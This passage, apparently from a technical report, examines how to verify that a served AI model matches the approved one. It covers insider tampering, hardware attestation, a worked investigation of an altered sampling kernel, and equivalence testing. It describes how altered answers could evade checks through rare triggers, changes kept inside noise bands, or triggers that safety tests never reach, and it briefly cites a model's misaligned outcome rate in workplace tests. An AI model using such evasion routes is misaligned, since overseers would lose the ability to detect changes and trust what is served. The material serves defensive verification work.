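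Investigators need evidence about people as well as software. They should find out who wrote and approved the change, what tests the author ran, whether the author already knew of the fault, and who stood to gain. One mistake in difficult code is normal, but several mistakes by the same person that all weaken the same safeguard would be hard to explain by chance.

They should also remember how common honest faults are. None of the eight cases involved proven tampering outside an experiment. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 serious faults is deliberate, and that half of the deliberate ones harm a single customer, compared with 1% of the accidental ones. If investigators find a fault that harms a single customer, the chance that it is deliberate is

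(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 5%

The real rates are unknown, but the example shows how a suspicious pattern can justify a closer investigation without justifying an accusation.

### Why averages miss rare changes

An insider who wants to avoid detection has a good reason to alter very few answers. Suppose the altered behavior appears on one prompt in a million. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include at least one such prompt is

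1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If one answer in a million is altered, a verifier would need to send about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer. At the same rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give about 100 altered answers every day.

A verifier that checks only the average may miss an altered answer even if its sample includes one. In the earlier Token-DiFR example, the wrong model's average margin was 230 times an honest provider's. If one answer in a million had that larger margin, the overall average would rise by about 0.02%, too little to distinguish from ordinary noise. The altered answer would stand out individually, so the verifier should score each answer separately and look at the extremes.

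Telling drift from tampering is harder than testing a large batch. Karvonen and colleagues reliably detect wrong configurations with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but they note that the result applies to the batch as a whole, not to each answer in it. They recommend random spot checks because a systematic error affects outputs consistently. A change with a rare trigger affects only some outputs, so spot checks could miss it.

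A developer could replay every answer instead, adding a fifth to a third to the computing time used to write the answers, but false alarms would still be a problem. If one answer in a million had been altered and the test wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 honest answers, there would be about ten false alarms for each altered answer.

The verifier can improve the odds of finding an altered answer by choosing prompts on subjects an attacker is likely to care about. If every altered answer concerns payments, and payments make up 1% of all prompts, 10,000 random prompts about payments have a 63% chance of producing an altered answer. But the verifier has to guess the subject correctly.

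A small average divergence is good evidence against a widespread change but almost no evidence against a rare one. A rare change can still be serious, since a single altered answer could put a security hole in software that thousands of people install.

Exact checks avoid this problem for the files they cover, because any edit to a file changes its hash, whether the edit affects every prompt or only one. They can work even when honest builds differ. Liu and Tsai point out that if only a few build environments are plausible, a verifier can rebuild the file in each of them and accept only an exact match with one of the results. This requires a complete record of those environments. Where honest variation forces the verifier to accept approximate matches instead, the measured detection floor shows how much scattered tampering could go unnoticed.

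### What hardware attestation would add

Most of these checks rely on records that an administrator could falsify. Hardware attestation is meant to reduce that reliance by using a secure enclave, also called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), like the one in Guo and colleagues' audits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes *remote attestation* as proof that the expected program is running, for a verifier who cannot inspect the machine directly.

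The proof starts with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which the chip boots only with signed firmware (its built-in software) and produces a report that a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor verifies. To cover a served model, the report would also have to include signed hashes of the loaded weights and software, which a verifier could compare with published values.

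Attestation can connect a particular answer to the model and software that produced it, which the hash of a stored file cannot do. An administrator who edits the log still cannot forge the chip's signature without its key.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking a model's weights on the GPU itself, because if the main processor checks them before they move to the GPU, someone could alter them in between.

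Attestation would have done little to prevent the wrong answers in most of the eight cases. Anthropic's corruption and sampling bugs were in software that the company had approved, so the hashes would have matched. The Claude Code faults came from a program outside the server. Attestation also cannot show that approved weights are safe, that reviewers caught every planted bug, or that a chip is free of defects. It covers the system prompt only if the provider includes it in what the hardware measures.

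It also protects better against insiders who attack through software than against those who can physically open the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that TEEs are designed to stop software attackers, including those who control the operating system. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), whose author supports the technology, criticizes its growing record of vulnerabilities and says the attestation infrastructure does not work at scale.

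As of September 2026, users of the main frontier models apparently could not verify them through attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document *confidential inference* (running a model inside a TEE). Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock do not offer it through their model APIs, although both companies sell the underlying technology.

In a post about confidential inference, Anthropic gives two reasons to adopt it, protecting model weights and keeping user data private. The contents list of its report with Pattern Labs, a security research firm, also includes attestation of the running software. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services and that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them. Users of such services still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others.

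Sources disagree about how practical this is for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that running the whole process inside a TEE is impractical because memory is limited and speed is lost. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's system, and almost none for one with 70 billion. The number of chips may be a bigger obstacle than speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, and Anthropic's models need tens of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise describes the approach as viable for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones.

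Attestation is harder when a provider uses several kinds of chips. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic also serves Claude on TPUs, so a solution that covers only Nvidia chips would leave some of Claude's answers unattested. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure, which seems optimistic for a company with several kinds of chips.

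### Investigating one divergence

Suppose a developer serves a closed model to a software company. With the company's permission, the developer's verification team replays 5,000 of the model's answers, using a test that wrongly flags about 1 in 100,000. The team expects no flags but gets 12. In each flagged answer, the model wrote a login routine without a security check that the reference copy included, and according to the logs, all 12 answers came from one server.

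The team first saves the evidence, which includes the answers, complete prompts, random seeds, settings, batch sizes and logs. It hashes the collection and gives a copy to someone outside the group that runs the servers. It takes the server out of service and copies its memory and disk before restarting it. The team also waits before turning on debugging tools, because these changed how Anthropic's top-k fault behaved. The developer's privacy rules may require the team to get the customer's consent before reading the prompts.

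The customer should keep its own copy of the records. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code used a user's own records, so it gave outsiders evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's account.

Next, the team checks the hashes of the weights, serving software, prompt template and system prompt against the approved release. This requires administrator access, but the server's usual administrator should not run the comparison. The team uses its own tool on the copied disk and memory, because altered software on the server could report false hashes. Everything matches except one sampling kernel, which can't be checked this way because the server compiles it for its own chip at startup and so it has no published hash. An unexplained mismatch would have justified calling in security investigators immediately.

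The team then replays the 12 requests on a clean machine with the same type of chip, software version and batch size. For this it needs the weights, seeds and sampling code, and it builds the software from source instead of copying the suspect server. The clean machine includes the security check in all 12 answers. Ordinary noise and a fault in the approved release are now poor explanations. (If the clean machine had also left out the check, the team would have tried another compiler or type of chip, in case the reference had the same fault.)

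The remaining possible causes are a defective chip, the compiled kernel and an unrecorded setting. The team changes one at a time. When it moves the suspect kernel to the clean machine, the security check disappears from the answers. When it installs a fresh kernel on the suspect server, the check returns. The team then rebuilds the kernel from its recorded source with the same compiler, and the result is not byte-for-byte identical to the suspect copy. The team needs an isolated copy of the production system for these tests, and someone who did not write the kernel should review the results.

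Changing one factor at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two factors combine, which may have been the case with Anthropic's length limit. If no single change had made a difference, the team would have had to test pairs, and ten factors make 45 pairs. Removing unneeded feature flags first, as OpenAI's Codex team did, leaves fewer pairs to test.

A customer without access to the weights could save its own records and repeat the prompts from another account or region, but it could not check the loaded files or replay the answers.

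The altered kernel blocks a single token. An engineer may have blocked it during an outage because it was breaking a file format, without realizing that the login check needed it. Or someone may have blocked it to interfere with the login check. The verifier cannot determine which happened by running more replays.

The team therefore refers the case to security investigators who do not report to the managers of the serving software, and preferably also to an outside auditor. They need access logs, code history and internal messages, and the authority to interview employees and suspend employees' access. The developer should replace the kernel and warn the customer without waiting for their conclusion, because the customer's login code is unsafe whatever the investigators find.

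## How much difference "same model" can allow

In the login example, the altered kernel blocks a single token and leaves the approved weights unchanged. Whether that server still runs "the same model" depends on how strict the standard for sameness is. The table lists five possible standards, roughly from strict to loose.

| Standard | Requirement | A pair that passes | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
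| Identical weight files | The files' hashes match | Kimi K2 on vLLM before and after the prompt template was corrected | Two 8-bit files that differ only in how they store zeros |
| Bit-exact outputs | The same request gives identical logits and tokens | EigenAI's service on two H100 machines | The same service on an H100 and an A100 |
| Calibrated numerical noise | Tokens differ from a reference by no more than honest runs do | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H200 and on four | Qwen3-30B-A3B in bf16 and with 4-bit weights |
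| Statistically indistinguishable answers | A test on two sets of answers finds no more difference than chance would produce | Gemma-2-9B and its 8-bit version, compared on 100 answers | A model with and without a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules |
| Equal scores within a margin | The scores differ by less than a limit set in advance | Llama 3.1 405B in bf16 and with 4-bit weights (86.79 and 86.78) | Llama-3.1-70B in bf16 and in NF4 on long texts (32 points lower) |

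The order is only rough, because a pair can meet a strict standard and fail a looser one. Kimi K2's valid tool calls rose from 218 to 1,007 when the developer corrected the template and other faults, although the weights stayed the same. The two 8-bit files have different hashes but hold the same numbers, so they should give the same answers on the same software.

The result of a statistical comparison also depends on how much data the tester collects. The rank test flagged 8-bit Gemma-2-9B in about 5% of trials, no more often than it should flag an unchanged model. A tester with many more answers might well have told the 8-bit version from the original.

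### Small losses and small edits

A customer who pays less for a quantized model may reasonably accept a score one point lower. That customer needs the last standard in the table and has little reason to care whether the bits match.

An auditor looking for tampering needs a cause that someone else can reproduce for any change to the weights, however small. Converting a model to 4 bits changes almost every weight, but anyone with the full recipe can repeat the conversion and check the result. An edit to a few hundred weights is far smaller on average but may do much more harm. Liu and Tsai showed that a targeted edit could change one of a model's predictions without their statistic detecting it.

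Equal scores on general knowledge are weak evidence that the behavior a safety evaluator saw in testing will carry over to the served model. Kaya found that neither the number of bits nor a general measure of quality predicted whether a small model's refusals would change.

Two versions of a model can also be close by one standard but not by another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used an AI judge to rate answers from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token agreement and perplexity did not rank the optimizations in the same order as the judge's ratings. One optimization, early exit, saves time by skipping some of the model's later layers. It badly reduced the quality of answers to multistep problems but barely harmed prose.

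### How MLPerf defines the same model

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons to measure how fast systems can run a trained model, already provides a working definition of "same model." A company could win by compressing the model until it was fast but inaccurate, so the rules set a minimum accuracy, usually as a percentage of a reference model's score.

These are three of the targets for version 6.1, as Nvidia gives them alongside its own results. The last column is simple multiplication.

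| Model | Reference score | Required share | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.91% correct | 99% | 81.09% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.13% correct | 99% | 82.30% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.43 on ROUGE-1 | 99.9% | 44.39 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a sample answer. Llama 2 must also meet targets on two related measures. Its answers must be more than 90% as long as the reference's, which stops a company from gaining speed by cutting them short.

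The rules also limit how a company may reach the target. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the Closed division, which compares hardware and software on equal terms, requires the same model as the reference implementation. The Open division allows a different or retrained model. Dell Technologies explained in an earlier round that the Closed division permits quantization, including calibration on sample data, but not retraining. So "same model" here means the original weights after a permitted change, with a score close enough to the reference.

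That leaves room for large changes to the weights. AMD used a 4-bit format for its version 6.0 submission with Llama 2 70B, so a hash of the weights would not have matched the original model's. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) reports that AMD's chips ran equally fast under the 99% and 99.9% targets, so the stricter target evidently did not require a slower, more precise version. The results show only that the answers scored almost as well on one set of questions, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that neither submission sacrificed output quality.

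MLCommons also had to address possible differences between the configuration tested for accuracy and the one timed for speed. For gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons (2026) measures accuracy on hard problems at high reasoning effort and speed on article summaries at low effort. Without further checks, a company could pass the accuracy test with one setup and run the speed test with a less accurate one. Version 6.0 therefore added two checks. TEST07 measures accuracy on science questions while the system runs in its performance mode. TEST09 requires the average answer length in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference's. MLCommons uses only one of its three accuracy datasets for TEST07 because using all three would take too many resources.

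These rules suit speed comparisons because a company that takes shortcuts to gain speed usually makes many answers slightly worse, which can show up in an average score. An insider who wants to sabotage a model doesn't need to lower its average score.

The DeepSeek-R1 benchmark has 4,388 questions. The reference answers about 3,594 correctly, and a submission needs about 3,559 to pass, so it can get about 35 fewer right. Many more answers than that can change, because answers that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong. A score above the reference also passes, although it may be just as good a sign that something has changed. Because the questions are known in advance, someone could alter the model's answers to other questions without affecting the score. Even if the questions were secret, a change triggered only by rare inputs would hardly affect the score.

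### Showing that two scores are the same

A small test can miss a real difference between a changed model and its original, so finding no significant difference does not show that the two are equally good, though testers often conclude that it does. Suppose a tester gives each of two models 100 separate questions. If their true success rates are 60% and 50%, a standard significance test will fail to detect the ten-point gap about 70% of the time.

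*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that two systems are equivalent. The tester declares a margin, *m*, the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then tries to reject both the claim that the second system is worse by at least *m* and the claim that it is better by at least *m*, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). If the data rule out both, the tester can call the systems equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

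The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any pair of systems passes if the margin is wide enough. A difference can be real and still fall inside the margin. Kübler and colleagues found a drop of 0.79 points after quantization that was almost certainly not due to chance. The probability they report implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the two versions would pass with a margin of 2 points and fail with a margin of 1.

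The acceptable difference depends on the purpose of the comparison. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of up to 10 points between the two languages, chosen to match the tolerance of its difficulty levels. All 12 models that scored high enough for the comparison passed, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin is reasonable for balancing puzzles but would be too wide to help a customer comparing two hosts.

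Narrow margins need a great deal of data. If two systems are equally accurate and the tester collects separate answers from each, the number needed per system is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here *p* is the success rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 gives each test a 90% chance of passing, so both pass about 80% of the time. With p = 0.60, a margin of one point (m = 0.01) and no true difference between the systems, the formula gives about 41,000 answers from each. If the second system were half a point worse, the tester would need about 119,000 from each, because the true difference would leave only half the margin.

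Singh's formula, given earlier, has a factor of 6.18 where this one has 8.56. When there is no true difference, the smaller factor gives each test an 80% chance of success, but both succeed only about 60% of the time. A customer who objects only to a loss needs only one of the tests, so they can use the smaller factor and would need about 29,700 answers per system.

### Asking both systems the same questions

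The tester needs far fewer answers if both systems get the same questions, as in Kübler and colleagues' comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this too. With the larger factor, and with *d* as the share of questions that exactly one of the two systems gets right, Singh's formula becomes

n = 8.56 × d / m²

In Singh's collection of published comparisons, the median of *d* was 12%. At that rate, a margin of one point requires about 10,300 questions, a quarter of the number that separate answers would require. Halving the margin would raise the number of questions back to about 41,000.

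The number of questions a test needs depends little on how hard the test is. For the same margin, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs only about a third as many questions as the easier MMLU, because compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 4.8% of GPQA questions and 14.0% of MMLU questions.

If the models sample their answers at random, the tester can also ask each question several times and average the results. For a test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points with pairing alone, and between 1 and 2 with averaging as well. But repeated answers give no information about questions outside the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all reworded versions of a question as a single unit when it calculates the uncertainty,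 because they are not independent questions.

That paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the true one, a confidence interval that appears to just fit within a one-point margin should extend two points either way.

The scoring has to stay fixed too. In a small exploratory study, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the score on school arithmetic rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. A tester who used one rule for the original and the other for the served copy would find a 33-point difference even if both produced identical text.

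Kaplan's method includes safeguards against this kind of mistake. It compares the original with itself, which should show no difference, and with a version known to be worse, which should fail. With a margin of 0.3 points on the judge's rating scale, 4-bit NF4 versions of both models passed in every subject tested, and 3-bit versions did worse by amounts that varied by model and subject. The NF4 result applies only to those models and tasks. Mekala and colleagues' much larger Llama model lost 32 points on long texts with the same format.

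Tests of dangerous behavior need especially narrow margins because the rates are often low. GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes in 3.0% of OpenAI's workplace tests with the confirmation policy. With a margin of one percentage point, a configuration could pass even if that rate rose by almost a third. A margin of 0.3 points, a tenth of the original rate, would require about 55,000 separate cases from each configuration. Few safety evaluations are that large, so evaluators who want to claim that two configurations are equally safe will usually have to accept a wider margin or pair their tests.

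### A rule in four layers

Since no single standard answers every question, a verifier could combine several:

1. The original weights match an approved file exactly, by hash.
2. If the operator transforms that file, for example by quantizing it, it declares how, and someone independent can repeat the work and get the same bytes.
3. Each approved combination of chip, software and settings has its own noise band, which the verifier sets in advance.
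4. Evaluators run the safety tests on the configuration that users actually get, including its prompts and filters.

Parts of this rule already exist elsewhere. EEMBC, which runs benchmarks for small devices, uses rules from MLCommons that specify which transformations a company may apply to the original model. It also requires a device to run the same firmware when tested for accuracy, speed and energy use, so a company cannot earn its accuracy score with one version and its speed score with another. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows results that are not bit-exact on different hardware, and says chip makers will get a set of tests with a tolerance for each operation.

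If each approved configuration had its own noise band, a noisy but honest setup, like the HuggingFace runs that Karvonen and colleagues excluded, would not widen the band for the others. But a dishonest provider would then have a reason to claim that an answer came from the noisiest approved configuration, so the verifier needs attestation or a trustworthy log to know which band applies.

The second layer would exclude most of today's downloads if verifiers applied it strictly, because the publishers in Liu and Tsai's census did not record the full build environment. It may also be impractical for quantization methods that run on GPUs.

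The fourth layer requires the most testing. A developer with three families of chips, two levels of precision and five system prompts has 30 combinations. Comparing each with the original on 10,300 questions would take over 300,000 answers for every release. Evaluators could instead send one set of questions through the production router, which would distribute them in the same proportions as users' requests. But at the initial rate of misrouting in Anthropic's routing error, only about 80 of 10,300 questions would have reached the wrong servers, too few to measure a modest loss of quality.

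Evaluators who test the served configuration should still run tests with the safeguards switched off, like AISI's tests of Astra. They should publish both results and say which configuration produced each.

Anthropic has promised to evaluate its production systems continuously and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt. These tests would meet part of the fourth layer's requirements, but they concern the quality of answers. A model can still write excellent code after becoming more willing to help with an attack, so the fourth layer would also require developers to repeat the safety tests.

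Even a provider that followed all four layers could serve altered answers. An insider could plant a bug in software before its approval, keep a change within the noise band, or give it a trigger that the safety tests never activate. The rule would leave insiders fewer ways to hide a change and give investigators better records.

### The case for strict determinism

A stricter rule would require bit-exact outputs instead of allowing a noise band. The main benefit is that an insider could no longer disguise a changed word as rounding. Engineers could find the cause of every mismatch, and nobody would have to argue about how much noise is too much. The rule would also remove most of the statistical work, because a single mismatched answer would justify an investigation.

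Batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens served per second by up to 74% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A provider that lost that much speed would need almost four times as many chips to serve the same users. Cankaya's proposal avoids this slowdown in serving but makes each check slower.

Strict determinism also restricts the choice of hardware. Anthropic would need an exact reference for each of its three families of chips. If one family failed or ran short, Anthropic could move users to another only if the verifier already had a reference for it. A small host might buy only one type of chip, which would make it more dependent on one manufacturer and more exposed to defects in that manufacturer's software.

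A strict rule would also delay repairs. When Anthropic fixed its sampling bug, it changed the calculation on purpose. Under a strict rule, a provider would have to update and approve the reference before deploying such a fix, while users kept getting bad answers. Going back to an earlier approved version would be quicker, because its reference would already exist. For a new fix, the rule could let two authorized people approve an emergency release, with a public log entry and a deadline for the missing tests. An insider might try to abuse this exception, so the verifier should examine emergency releases more closely than routine ones.

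Bit-exactness also proves only that two systems made the same calculation, so a reference that shares the service's bugs will still match it.

A provider could reduce the cost by using deterministic servers only for some requests, such as those from a bank or a hospital. This would work if the customer chose the service openly and the provider checked every answer the service gave. It would not work for auditing everyone else, because if only the requests chosen for an audit went to deterministic servers, an insider would know which answers not to tamper with.
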